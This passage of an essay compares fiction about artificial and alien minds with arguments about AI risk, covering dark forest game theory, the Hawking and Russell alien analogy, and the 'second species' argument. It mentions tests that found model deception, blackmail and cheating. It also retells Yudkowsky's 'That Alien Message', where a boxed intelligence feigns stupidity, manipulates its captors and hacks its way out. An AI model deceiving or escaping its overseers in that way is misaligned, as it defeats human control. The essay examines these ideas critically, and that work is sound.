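It is also unclear whether designers could follow Bryson's rule. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has experiences or interests that matter morally, so a company might build what she forbids without knowing it. She cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should err on the side of caution, because trivialising a sentient being would be terrible. She replies that caution also takes attention and resources away from people. I think both sides accept that we could either neglect a sentient machine or waste care on one that isn't sentient, but they disagree about how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

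The philosopher Steve Petersen rejects both the accusation and Bryson's answer to it. He thinks people could create artificial persons with full ethical standing, and that giving them menial work would not have to be slavery. He argues that a person designed to deeply want to do laundry would be fulfilling their own desires, and that nobody chooses their basic desires anyway. Douglas Adams had already mocked the idea in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where a cow bred to want to be eaten recommends its own shoulder to diners. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza raise a similar objection. They argue that a being with the moral standing of a human should be able to appreciate its own worth, and that a designer who prevents this has wronged it, however content it is. Petersen's case is strongest for someone who enjoys laundry and could give it up, but buyers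 may not want a servant with that freedom.

### Robots who stand for people

Hermann argues that readers misunderstand fiction when they look to it for what AI can do, or might do to us, because the wish to tell a dramatic story comes first and requires certain kinds of AI. If the plot needs a robot that nobody can tell from a human being, the producers hire an actor, and audiences then watch a human being suffer. Robots with bodies tend to stand for people who lack equal rights, while all-powerful computers stand for dictatorships, or for any structure that makes one person feel helpless. In *Star Trek*, the android Data has to win his freedom at a hearing, and his story is about what it takes for others to accept someone as an equal. The computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* can represent organisations that blame "human error" because they cannot admit their own flaws.

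On this reading, *R.U.R.* is a play about factory workers, so its revolt is not evidence that machines will rebel. Our sympathy for the robots doesn't show that we owe machines anything either, because we are really sympathising with the workers. Hermann's argument therefore somewhat weakens both the fear of an uprising and the slavery critique, though it doesn't affect objections to what the stories imply about *people*. She adds that literal readings distract from how companies and governments already use AI to score, surveil and discriminate against people. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) agrees that stories about AI are often also about slavery, labour or racism, but is more favourable to reading them for their warnings, because fiction lets the public examine a fear that sounds far-fetched and then either dismiss it or take it more seriously.

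Hermann makes her case with famous films, where it is easiest to make, and she acknowledges that other depictions don't fit. She also relies on the claim that machines have no intentions. That would be a reason to dismiss Čapek's rebels and the fisherman's genie, but not Wiener's bottle factory, which ruins its owner without having any intentions. Even "The Monkey's Paw" is about people if we read it her way. A holy man put the spell on the paw to show that fate rules our lives and that those who interfere with it will be sorry. Jacobs was writing about human presumption, but people can still make the father's mistake of leaving out what they take for granted when they give instructions to a machine.

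## How do first-contact and alien-visitor stories portray an intelligence?

A first-contact story is about the first meeting, or first exchange of signals, between humans and a non-human intelligence. Nobody on Earth made this intelligence, whereas in the servant stories people make the other mind, or find it in a bottle and give it orders. In an alien-visitor story, the intelligence comes to Earth, and humans have to decide how to treat it. In both kinds of story, the author has to invent what the intelligence wants and what it is to us: an enemy, a supplier of inventions, a trading partner, a police force, or something nobody can understand.

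### Invaders on the European model

The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) invade Earth because their own planet is cooling. They land in Surrey, burn a delegation that approaches under a white flag, and drive people out of London. Human weapons hardly slow them, but the Martians die because they have no resistance to Earth's bacteria.

Before the Martians invade in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, the narrator asks readers not to judge them too harshly. He says that humans wiped out the dodo and that European settlers exterminated the Tasmanians within fifty years. "Are we such apostles of mercy as to complain" if the Martians do the same? Wells was wrong that no Tasmanians survived, since thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive today. His narrator also counts them among the "inferior races". But the comparison puts British readers in the place of people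 the British had invaded.

In *The War of the Worlds*, H. G. Wells treats intelligence as technical power, which a mind can have without any sympathy. The Martians' goals come from generations of scarcity on Mars, not from hatred of us, and they hold power because they have better weapons. The narrator compares their invasion to the European colonists' war of extermination against the Tasmanians, and suggests that the Martians owe us roughly the same mercy those colonists showed.

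The physicist Stephen Hawking cited Columbus as a reason not to advertise our existence to aliens. Hickman and Boatright (2017), in *Stranger danger*, add cases from other species, such as the mammoth-sized animals of the Americas and the moas of New Zealand, which died out soon after people arrived. They also list the weaknesses of these comparisons. All the creatures involved evolved on Earth and met in person, whereas first contact would probably be by radio. No case involves two intelligent but unrelated species, as contact with aliens would. They also collected only tragic encounters, so their list can't show how often encounters end well.

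Wright and Oman-Reagan (2017), in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI*, trace the same colonial history in scientists' own arguments about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). The astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975 that any aliens would have colonised the Galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth". His "we" includes the colonisers and leaves out everyone they colonised, and he seems less aware than Wells was of drawing on that history.

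### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second in a trilogy, turns the threat framing into an argument that reaches every civilisation in the universe. Invaders from a planet called Trisolaris are on their way to Earth, and a sociologist, Luo Ji, works out why the sky is silent. Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, sets out most of his reasoning, which runs as follows:

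1. Survival is the primary need of every civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the total matter in the universe stays the same.
3. One civilisation can't tell whether another is benevolent, or whether the other thinks *it* is benevolent, and so on without end. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion.
4. A weak civilisation may overtake a strong one in less time than a message takes to travel between them. This is the technological explosion, and it means that weakness is no proof of harmlessness.
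5. So every civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other whose location it learns.

Liu compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each of whom shoots at any sign of life. Luo Ji uses this theory to save Earth. He threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would expose Earth too, and the invaders stop.

Zhang notes that this closely follows neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states seek survival, can't be sure of one another's intentions, and behave alike whatever their internal politics. It also makes a mind's character irrelevant, because benevolent and murderous civilisations alike should attack others and are themselves targets.

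*Dark Forest Theory* (Ou, 2026) rebuilds Liu's argument with game theory and shows that its two axioms alone do not rule out peace. Two civilisations could want survival above all and share finite matter, yet live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, if a third party enforced treaties, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they were close enough to deal with each other often. Luo Ji's threat is a fifth way, since for decades it keeps two civilisations that have found each other from destroying each other.

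Ou then grants Liu the conditions he needs and asks what follows. Suppose two civilisations have just located each other. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target, *r* the chance that the other side strikes, *M* the loss from extinction, and *K* the cost of striking. A civilisation that waits expects to lose *rqM*. One that strikes may fail, and then the target strikes back, so it expects to lose (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is better only if

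*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

If extinction is overwhelmingly bad, *M* is huge and the last term nearly vanishes, leaving 1 − *q*. A civilisation whose strikes succeed nine times in ten should then strike once it puts the chance of an attack above 10%, while one whose strikes succeed three times in ten should wait unless that chance is above 70%. Even an unlimited fear of extinction doesn't justify striking at the slightest suspicion, because a failed strike can also bring extinction.

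The chain of suspicion is supposed to raise *r*, the chance that a stranger strikes, to certainty. Suppose one civilisation in ten is hostile and strikes succeed seven times in ten, so striking is safer once *r* exceeds about 30%. A peaceful civilisation that expects only hostile ones to strike puts *r* at 10% and waits. If it considers how others see it, it concludes that other peaceful civilisations will wait too, and the chain stops. But if every peaceful civilisation expects the others to strike, *r* is 100% and they all strike. Either expectation sustains itself once peaceful civilisations share it. A civilisation that doesn't know which expectation the others hold might give even odds that a peaceful stranger strikes. That puts *r* at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, so striking is safer. Liu's conclusion can therefore hold between civilisations that have found each other, but it depends on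 how well weapons work and what everyone expects. The calculation doesn't use the second axiom's claim that matter is finite, though that sounds like the reason for the killing.

The advice to hide is more robust because it requires a civilisation to believe only that some hunters exist. Ou finds that hiding is better than broadcasting whenever the added extinction risk from being easier to find, multiplied by *M*, exceeds the gains from contact plus the losses from hiding. If broadcasting raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points, and detection raises the chance of destruction by 5 percentage points, then broadcasting raises the chance of destruction by 0.5 percentage points. A civilisation that values survival enough will stay quiet to avoid even that small risk.

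Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, agrees that hunters are worth fearing but rejects the conclusion that every civilisation should become one. His main objection is that space is transparent, so a civilisation with good enough telescopes could inspect every star. Keeping quiet would hardly lower the chance of detection, and the hunters would already have found us. He also asks who would exterminate anyone if everyone were hiding their weapons. A hunter might be able to build weapons out of sight, but it would then have to use them without giving itself away.

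Ou also simulated civilisations that follow these rules while growing at different speeds. They struck 68% of the civilisations they found that were no more than a fifth of their size, 1% of their equals, and none that were larger. This happened whether or not any civilisations were hostile. When strikes cost a hundred times as much, first strikes nearly ceased. The simulation produces something like Liu's forest, but with strong civilisations destroying young ones at little cost rather than equals trapped by mutual fear. Ou says that the simulation illustrates the theory and is not evidence about the real universe.

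Liu's hunters know that other hunters may be watching, but many analyses of the decision to strike leave out that possibility. Dam (2026), in the preprint *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the decision and found that ten assume a known set of players. Dam asks how the case for striking changes if the striker may have missed someone. In one example, a civilisation knows that its neighbour will attack it at every opportunity. If nobody else is around, it can expect to survive to the start of 2.63 of the next three periods by striking, compared with 1.91 by doing nothing. But an unseen third civilisation might destroy the neighbour and then protect the first civilisation, unless it saw the first civilisation strike, in which case it would attack the first civilisation instead. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the first civilisation believes, only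 if it puts the chance of any unseen party acting at 44.5% or less. Over two hundred periods after the first, that limit drops to 3.9%.

Above the limit, Dam shows only that *some* belief would favour restraint, and that belief may be odd. The result means that a civilisation can't justify a strike solely by what it knows about its target, but it isn't an argument for peace, and Dam doesn't recommend a course of action. A broadcast like Luo Ji's raises a different problem, which involves third parties. If many civilisations would benefit from a strike, each may leave the risk of striking to another. Navarro and Pereau apply this dilemma to the dark forest in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*.

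Liu also treats each species as a single agent with one permanent policy, even though the humans in his own trilogy disagree about almost everything. Wright and Oman-Reagan call this assumption the monocultural fallacy when SETI researchers make it. A faction could defy its civilisation's policy by broadcasting when the rest want to hide, or by refusing to shoot when the rest want to hunt.

Zhang objects more to the plot than to the logic. In Liu's story, survival repeatedly depends on ruthless men, and compassion leads to disaster. When Cheng Xin, a woman, becomes responsible for carrying out the threat that protects Earth, the invaders correctly judge that she won't do it, and they attack at once. Zhang grants that depicting a brutal universe isn't the same as recommending one. But many readers on Chinese social media cite the dark forest as a plain truth, and some use it to explain relations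 between China and the United States.

### Visitors who bring something useful

In Walter Tevis's novel *The Man Who Fell to Earth* (1963), an alien named Thomas Jerome Newton comes from a planet that war and drought have nearly emptied. He takes a set of inventions to a patent lawyer and makes a fortune, which he needs to build a ship to fetch the survivors. He also hopes that his people can keep humans from destroying themselves with nuclear weapons. Customers buy his colour film without asking where it came from, but a chemist asks because the film is too good.

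Government agents then arrest Newton and examine him. They X-ray his eyes although he begs them not to, and the X-rays blind him. He gives up on the ship and drinks. Both the people who bought his inventions and the people who examined him want what they can get out of him and don't care about his dying planet.

In *Roadside Picnic* (1972), by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, aliens have visited Earth and left without meeting anyone. Their landing sites are full of objects that defy known physics, and smugglers called stalkers risk their lives to bring these out and sell them. People run cars on some of the objects, but nobody knows what any of them is for, and a scientist suspects that we are hammering nails with microscopes. He also guesses that the aliens had stopped for a picnic by the road, and that we are like the insects crawling through their litter, which gives the novel its title. The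 novel still treats alien intelligence as a source of useful resources, but drops the flattering idea that the aliens meant to help us.

Neill Blomkamp's film *District 9* (2009) portrays aliens as refugees. Their ship stalls over Johannesburg, and the authorities confine them to a slum. The title echoes District Six in Cape Town, from which the apartheid government expelled its Black and Coloured residents. A company called MNU runs the camp and wants the aliens' weapons, which fire only for someone with alien DNA. When an official named Wikus starts turning into an alien after an accident, he becomes valuable to the company and loses his rights within a few hours. MNU forces him to test the guns, one of them on a living alien, and then plans to cut him up for his tissue.

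In Damon Knight's short story "To Serve Man" (1950), the alien Kanamit give humans cheap power, plentiful food and a device that makes armies useless. They pass a lie detector test when they say they want to bring humans the peace and plenty they themselves enjoy, and people queue to visit their planet. A translator who has worked out the title of one of their books, *How to Serve Man*, eventually reads enough of the first chapter to see that it is a cookbook. The gifts work as promised, but the Kanamit provide for humans as a farmer feeds and protects his cattle.

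### Two ships that can't go home

In Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (1945), a human ship and an alien ship meet in the Crab Nebula. Neither crew wants to fight, but neither dares to go home, because the other might follow and find its planet, and neither dares to let the other leave. Leinster posed this problem more than sixty years before Liu did, and he solves it without either crew establishing the other's intentions.

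The crews swap ships after each side strips its own of weapons, star charts and tracking equipment. Neither can trace the other, and each goes home with foreign technology to study. Before the swap, a young human officer and his alien counterpart have been telling each other dirty jokes. The humans force the exchange by threatening to blow up both ships, and discover that the aliens had the same plan and were about to make the same threat.

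The swap works because each crew can inspect the ship it will fly. Trust in the other crew's goodwill would have been harder to establish. The swap also requires the crews to have about the same power and similar technology, with no time lag between them. An alien crew a thousand years ahead would have had no reason to trade.

The Soviet writer Ivan Yefremov answered Leinster in "The Heart of the Serpent" (1959), in which a human crew reads Leinster's story and finds it absurd. They think that a society able to travel between stars must have outgrown war. Wright and Oman-Reagan trace the idea that societies progress from violent and primitive to enlightened and advanced to nineteenth-century theories of social progress, which scholars have since abandoned. Wells's Martians and Yefremov's humans are incompatible pictures of what advancement does to a mind, and neither author had any evidence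 for his.

### Police from space, and a computer by radio

Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (1940) opens in Washington, where a godlike visitor, Klaatu, steps out of his ship and a madman shoots him dead. Gnut, the robot that came with him, stands motionless while a museum puts him on display. A reporter hides there at night and finds that Gnut is secretly trying to recreate Klaatu from a recording of his voice. As they part, the reporter asks the robot to tell his master that the death was an accident. Gnut answers that he is the master, though everyone had assumed Klaatu was in charge because he looked like a man.

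In the film version, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), Klaatu explains that the planets he represents built a race of robots to patrol space and gave them complete power over everyone in matters of aggression. The planets can't take that power back. He warns that the robots will destroy Earth if humans carry their violence into space.

Klaatu presents the robot enforcers as a success, and the film gives viewers no reason to doubt him. His people solved the problem of trust by setting up an enforcer that nobody can bribe or overrule, which Liu's universe lacks. But they can't correct it either, and only the robots can decide what counts as aggression. In Williamson's "With Folded Hands", machines that nobody can overrule take away kitchen knives. The film's robot differs mainly in having a narrower mandate, and his makers can only hope that he keeps interpreting it narrowly.

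In the BBC serial *A for Andromeda* (1961), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and the producer John Elliot, a radio telescope picks up a message from aliens who never visit Earth themselves. The message contains the design for a computer and a program to run on it. The British government builds the machine in Scotland. The computer asks questions about human biology, then provides instructions for making living tissue and eventually a young woman, Andromeda, who acts as its link with people. It also designs missiles, so ministers protect it. John Fleming, the physicist who worked out what the message was, becomes convinced that the machine means to take control and destroys it with an axe.

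The senders cannot act on Earth themselves, so each stage of their plan depends on people here building the next piece. The government never stops the work because, at every stage, some official finds the machine too useful. Fleming sees the computer as a threat and the ministers see it as a resource, and both are right about what it can do. Neither knows whether its goals came from the senders or it formed them after it began to run.

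### When nobody understands the message

Nearly all these plots depend on the two sides being able to talk. *A Philosophy of First Contact* (Simons, 2021) sorts science fiction by how it overcomes the difficulty of communicating.

| Solution | How contact works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct understanding | The aliens speak English, or a gadget translates | Clarke's *Childhood's End*; Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* |
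| "Kill it before it breeds" | The shooting starts before anyone tries to talk | Heinlein's *Starship Troopers*; Card's *Ender's Game* |
| Mathematical universality | Both sides know mathematics, and the rest follows | Sagan's *Contact* |
| Mystical or mental unity | A gifted person has a telepathic or intuitive link | Asimov's *Nemesis*; Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land* |
| Rejection of cognitive universality | Humans may lack even the right questions | Lem's *Solaris* and *His Master's Voice* |

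Simons finds only the last approach interesting, because the others assume success or avoid the problem. Prime numbers can show that a signal is artificial, but a conversation requires much more. He puts *The War of the Worlds* in the second group, which isn't quite fair. Wells's narrator wonders about the difficulties of translation while the cylinder is still closed, and people carrying a white flag die trying to communicate with the Martians.

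In *His Master's Voice*, Stanisław Lem used the phrase "the myth of our cognitive universality" for the belief that humans are ready to understand any information, however foreign its source. In the novel, scientists at a secret American project study what looks like a message from the stars. They decode enough to produce a strange substance. Two of them find signs of a weapon and hide the discovery until further tests show that the weapon wouldn't work. The scientists never find out what the message is about, or for certain whether it is a message. The narrator compares them to a savage who warms himself at a fire of burning books and thinks he has made good use of them.

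In *Solaris* (1961), the alien mind is an ocean that covers a planet. It rebuilds the instruments that scientists lower into it, and the signals that come back never repeat. Generations of research fill libraries but produce no agreed conclusion. After the scientists bombard the ocean with X-rays, people from their memories start to appear on the research station. The psychologist Kris Kelvin wakes to find his dead wife beside him. Nobody can tell whether she is a gift, a punishment, an experiment or something like a reflex. The novel doesn't explain where the ocean's goals come from, because Kelvin can't establish that it has any.

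In Lem's later novel *Fiasco*, humans reach an inhabited planet whose people won't talk to them, and they wreck its moon to try to force a reply. They finally land an envoy, who realises that some mounds like termite hills are the inhabitants. But he has already missed his deadline to report back, so his ship destroys the planet's civilisation.

Hickman and Boatright give a reason Lem might be right about radio. They cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the shared practices of those who use them. People understand each other's language because they share a way of life, tone, gesture and surroundings, none of which a radio signal carries. A signal can convey mathematics, because the form of a message can display a numerical pattern, but they doubt that it could convey much else.

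Simons thinks Lem goes too far in treating failure as certain, and compares first contact with the discovery of electromagnetism. When Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that an electric current deflects a compass needle, researchers had no theory of the effect and, according to the historian Friedrich Steinle, no language in which to state their results. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday experimented until they had such a language. On this view, nobody can know in advance whether contact will succeed, and finding the right questions requires instruments as well as words. The comparison is limited because a compass needle responds the same way every time and Lem's ocean does not. But Lem chose to make the ocean behave that way, just as Sagan chose to make his aliens helpful.

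### Understanding that changes the person who understands

In Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998), the job of communicating with alien visitors goes to a linguist, Louise Banks. She tells the army that she can't learn their language from recordings and has to deal with them face to face. The aliens, called heptapods because they have seven limbs, sit behind a sort of screen while she and a physicist point at things, act out verbs and compare notes. She learns the language this way over a period of months.

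Mathematics is less help in communicating with the heptapods than Sagan would expect. They can't make sense of simple human physics until the physicist tries Fermat's principle. We usually describe light bending as a sequence in which a ray passes from air into water, slows and changes direction. Fermat's principle says that the ray follows the quickest route between its starting point and its end point, like a lifeguard who runs along the beach before swimming out. To pick the quickest route, one has to know the destination first. The heptapods find this version elementary, and their writing works in the same way, since a writer must know the whole sentence before drawing the first stroke.

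As Louise becomes fluent, she begins to know her future as well as her past. She learns that she will have a daughter who will die at twenty-five, and she goes on to have her. The heptapods leave, and nobody finds out why they came. They have given Louise a different way of experiencing her life, but no weapon or invention.

Denis Villeneuve's film *Arrival* (2016) adds the framings that Chiang left out. Governments read a heptapod phrase as an offer of a weapon and prepare to attack. Louise suspects that the word could also mean "tool", and that the Chinese team has been using mahjong to communicate, which would have turned every exchange into opposition, victory and defeat. The film also gives the aliens a motive. Emily Harnett explains in Lit Hub's *Nihilism or Wonder?* that they teach Louise their language as a favour they hope humans will return in 3,000 years. This motive makes for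 a better ending, but it turns the visit back into a trade.

Harnett contrasts *Arrival* with *Life* (2017), in which a Martian organism preys on the crew of a space station while an astronaut explains that it doesn't hate anyone and only wants to survive. She objects that *Life* leaves nothing to discover about its alien, because it turns out to want what we already know all living things want. Hickman and Boatright prefer *Life* as science fiction and call *Arrival* "wildly optimistic" about the aliens' kindness and our chances of decoding their language. They are probably right about our chances, and there is no reason to think that grammar could show anyone the future. But we can reject clairvoyance and still keep Chiang's more modest idea that people who came to understand such a mind might change what they want from it.

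### What use and fear have in common

In these stories, people easily switch between seeing the visitor as a resource and seeing it as a threat. Wells's narrator ends by noting how much science has gained from the dead Martians' machines. Tevis's Newton is a supplier until the government notices him. MNU fears the aliens' weapons and also wants to sell them. Usually the visitor hasn't changed, and people have only revised their estimate of what it will do for them or to them. In both views, the other mind matters only for its effect on us, so people who hold either one can leave open whether it suffers, what it was doing before it met us, and whether our plans would harm it.

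In *The Allegory of the Alien Invasion* (2015), the philosopher Lisa Kretz imagines humans living under cleverer, stronger aliens. The aliens, who like the taste of human flesh, keep people in pens, breed the docile ones and hunt the rest for trophies. They think humans are slow and brutish because we lack their telepathic language, and they ignore our every attempt to communicate. Some of them keep humans as pets and march in protest against the farms. The narrator says that being cleverer and stronger doesn't give the aliens the right to do as they like with us, but admits that humans never applied this rule when they were dominant.

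Kretz's analogy works for her argument about farm animals, because anyone who thinks the aliens do wrong can't defend a human farm merely by pointing to human intelligence. It helps less with a less familiar mind, because her aliens can easily see that their captive humans suffer. By contrast, the scientists in *Solaris* bombarded the ocean with X-rays without knowing whether it could feel them.

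## What have writers on AI argued from the arrival of aliens?

Writers on AI usually borrow only the opening of a first-contact story, in which people learn that a non-human intelligence is on its way. They then ask how sensible people would respond to the news.

### A message from a superior civilisation

The best-known version of this argument is in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), by Hawking, his fellow physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked readers to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation saying that it would arrive in a few decades. They thought we would probably not reply, "OK, call us when you get here", but that we were responding to AI in more or less that way. They saw little serious research on AI's risks outside a few non-profit institutes.

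Russell used the idea again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In TIME's summary, the aliens email a warning that they will arrive in 30–50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply.

As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. If we learned that a civilisation far more capable than ours would arrive within a few decades, we ought to start preparing now.
2. AI far more capable than us may well exist within a few decades.
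3. The reasons for preparing for the aliens apply to AI too.
4. So we ought to start preparing for AI now.

Writers have drawn modest conclusions from the comparison with aliens. Hawking and colleagues wanted everyone to ask what they could do to improve the odds of a good outcome. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, reads Russell as asking only for a few people to look into the problem.

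The premise about the aliens is hard to reject. According to Centauri Dreams (2010), a website about interstellar exploration, people widely assume that contact would either devastate us or bring a benign transfer of knowledge. Hawking expected devastation, and Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, discusses that warning alongside Hawking's later one about AI. Even people who expected to gain knowledge would want to prepare, if only to decide who should receive it.

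The premise about timing is weaker than the email suggests, because nobody can announce AI's arrival date the way the aliens announce theirs. Russell's own estimate, which Hanson quotes, was about eighty years, but he called the arrival of superintelligent AI inherently unpredictable. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could be one or two years away, or much further. If the preparations take a long time, an unknown date is still a reason to start early, but it makes it hard to say how much other work we should drop for them.

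The aliens in the email are also coming whatever we do, while AI will arrive only if people keep building it. The story therefore leaves out the option of not building it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2026, told ABC News that creating superintelligence is like summoning an alien species, according to Life.ru's *«Довольно страшно»*. "Summoning" is a better verb because people can decide not to do it.

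Amodei's essay of January 2026 makes AI sound more like an approaching alien fleet. He calls stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian governments would carry on. By September, Life.ru reports, he was proposing that developers slow work on the most powerful models so that safety measures could keep up. Whether AI is like an alien arrival depends partly on whether the people building it can agree to wait, so a writer who makes the comparison has already taken a position on that.

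### The second species

A related argument leaves out the aliens. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named it the "second species" argument in 2020, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Its premises are that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that those systems will pursue large-scale goals on their own, and that those goals will conflict with ours. Its conclusion is that the systems will then control humanity's future.

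Russell's version in *Human Compatible* is the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests and poaching. Russell adds that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans, though gorillas have not benefited from coming first.

The comparison with gorillas supports the claim that intelligence brings power, but it rests on a single case. Humans also overpowered gorillas through tools, numbers and institutions built up over thousands of years, rather than through individual cleverness, and within our own species the cleverest people are seldom in charge. An AI system wouldn't have to start from scratch, since it could learn from the written record of that process and could copy itself. That point needs a separate argument, though, because the comparison doesn't support it.

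The word "species" also suggests a group with common interests. Copies of one model might cooperate closely, but it isn't obvious why systems built by rival companies would side with each other against people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, also has doubts about the story.

The claim that AI's goals will conflict with ours is the most disputed. A common argument is that gaining power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained on many different tasks will learn to seek it. Amodei objects that this treats "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" as proof. He says that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from their training text and don't single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He accepts a weaker version, in which training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and destructive. This makes the risk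 real, but doesn't make disaster the expected result.

### An alien that people build themselves

In the blog post *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, gracekind (2025) calls the comparison between AI and aliens flawed because humans will have chances to shape AI that they would not have with an alien civilisation. Developers choose a model's training data and which of its answers to reward. They can test it in the same invented emergency a thousand times, examine its internal calculations while it responds, and retrain or delete it if they dislike what they find.

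gracekind goes on to ask what exactly would make an invasion dangerous, and lists possibilities that include alien diseases, the destruction of our habitat for its resources, and extermination through malice, competition or plain indifference. gracekind thinks most of them unlikely. The list is useful for testing the analogy, though, because it shows how little of the danger comes from outer space. Alien germs have no close equivalent in software. But a powerful agent could ruin our habitat or ignore our interests wherever it came from, provided that its goals left us out.

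So the disagreement is mostly about goals, and developers have less control over an AI's goals than the word "build" suggests. Amodei says that training an AI system is more like growing something than building it. Companies want their models to follow instructions, but tests have still found deception, blackmail and cheating. Wiener's checkers program raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

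The reply justifies preparing, but the analogy still fails, because a developer who can't choose a model's goals directly can still look for bad ones and try again. But Amodei notes that models behave differently in different circumstances, and a problem that arises in training may not appear in testing. Even so, most of the useful preparation is work on training and testing rather than defence, and it has to happen before and during the system's construction. Far more of this work is being done now than in 2014. Amodei writes of thousands of researchers who have made careers of understanding and steering AI models.

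### Humanity in the box

Developers who find a problem might keep the system on an isolated computer where it can only exchange messages with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the institutes that Hawking's article named, wrote a story about why this might not work. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts humans in the AI's position and aliens in the position of the developers.

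The humans in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so each change carries one bit of information. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, which take about a month and a half.

People work out that the bits form a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, with 32 bits in each cell. Neighbouring cells resemble each other, as they would in a picture, but more strongly in one direction than in the other, which people wouldn't expect from an ordinary flat picture. After years of argument, two theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, flattened onto two dimensions. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step according to a fixed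 rule. To catch theories that merely fit the data they came from, researchers show new students only the first 32 rows and see how well the students' models predict the remaining 224.

Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to show that the five-dimensional objects have moved slightly and to rule out the automaton theories. A third grid, after another ten years, shows how the motion is changing, and people have to substantially revise their physics. By the fifth, the grid looks almost exactly as people expected.

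The grids are frames of a video. In a video of a falling apple, one frame gives the apple's position, two give its speed and three give its acceleration. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, at least as one hypothesis among others. He is responding to people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, but thinks the limit is so far above what humans achieve that it offers no protection. A single bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so 20 bits could at best pick out one possibility in about a million. Each grid contains more than four million bits, though many of them may be redundant.

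Over the following millennia, the video shows creatures with tentacles trying to teach humanity the word for "rock". People conclude that the senders aren't very bright, and that our universe is a simulation running on one of their computers. They decide to escape, and to act stupid until they do. After a million years the aliens explain how to reply. Humanity learns their psychology, talks them into providing Internet access, breaks into their servers, and pays an unsuspecting alien to mix the contents of some vials that arrive by post. The mixture produces tiny machines, which build better ones. This takes three alien days from the start of the conversation, or half a billion years on Earth.

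These figures imply that humanity thinks about 60 billion times faster than its captors. Much of the story depends on that speed advantage, and people who forecast real AI have suggested much smaller ones.

| How much faster the AI thinks | What three days outside amount to for the AI |
|---|---|
| 10 times (Amodei's low figure for powerful AI) | 30 days |
| 100 times (Amodei's high figure) | About 10 months |
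| 1 million times (Yudkowsky wrote of "millions" in TIME in 2023) | About 8,200 years |
| 60 billion times (*That Alien Message*) | About 500 million years |

A prisoner who has ten months to think while the guard goes home for the weekend still has a long time to plan an escape. Putting the reader inside the box makes it easier to see that an AI there could think while it waits for the next question, though we tend to picture it as sitting idle. A slow, narrow channel may also frustrate the people outside more than the AI.

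### What the thinkers already had

The humans in Yudkowsky's story have more to work with than a single program looking at an apple: billions of brains, the largest computers on the planet, all of mathematics, and experience of a physical world somewhat like the one in the video. So the story is about what might follow if a machine had a whole civilisation's capacity for thought, but it gives no reason to expect such a machine.

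Even with all this help, they spend ten years unable to choose between their two leading theories, until 128 new bits of data let them settle the question. Yudkowsky means this to show how much they learn from a little data, but it also shows that cleverness could not replace the data they were missing. His example of a webcam video of a falling apple has the same problem. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity differs from Newton's theory by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence might well think of Einstein's theory, as Yudkowsky says, but the video would give it almost no reason to prefer that theory to Newton's.

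The escape also seems too easy, because the humans simulate the aliens' chemistry and the vials then work the first time. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an earlier essay about the benefits of AI, Amodei lists limits on what intelligence can achieve. Cells take time to grow, and experiments often have to be done one after another. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but lack the data to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles in time, but the three days in the story are a short time for growing a cell culture.

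These objections weaken the timetable more than the lesson about containment, because persuading a guard or breaking into a network doesn't require new physics or much laboratory work. The more serious weakness in that lesson is that humanity keeps its secret for half a billion years without one person warning the aliens, which is the monocultural fallacy again. In any case, few companies now keep their systems in anything like the box Yudkowsky had in mind, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes Internet access.

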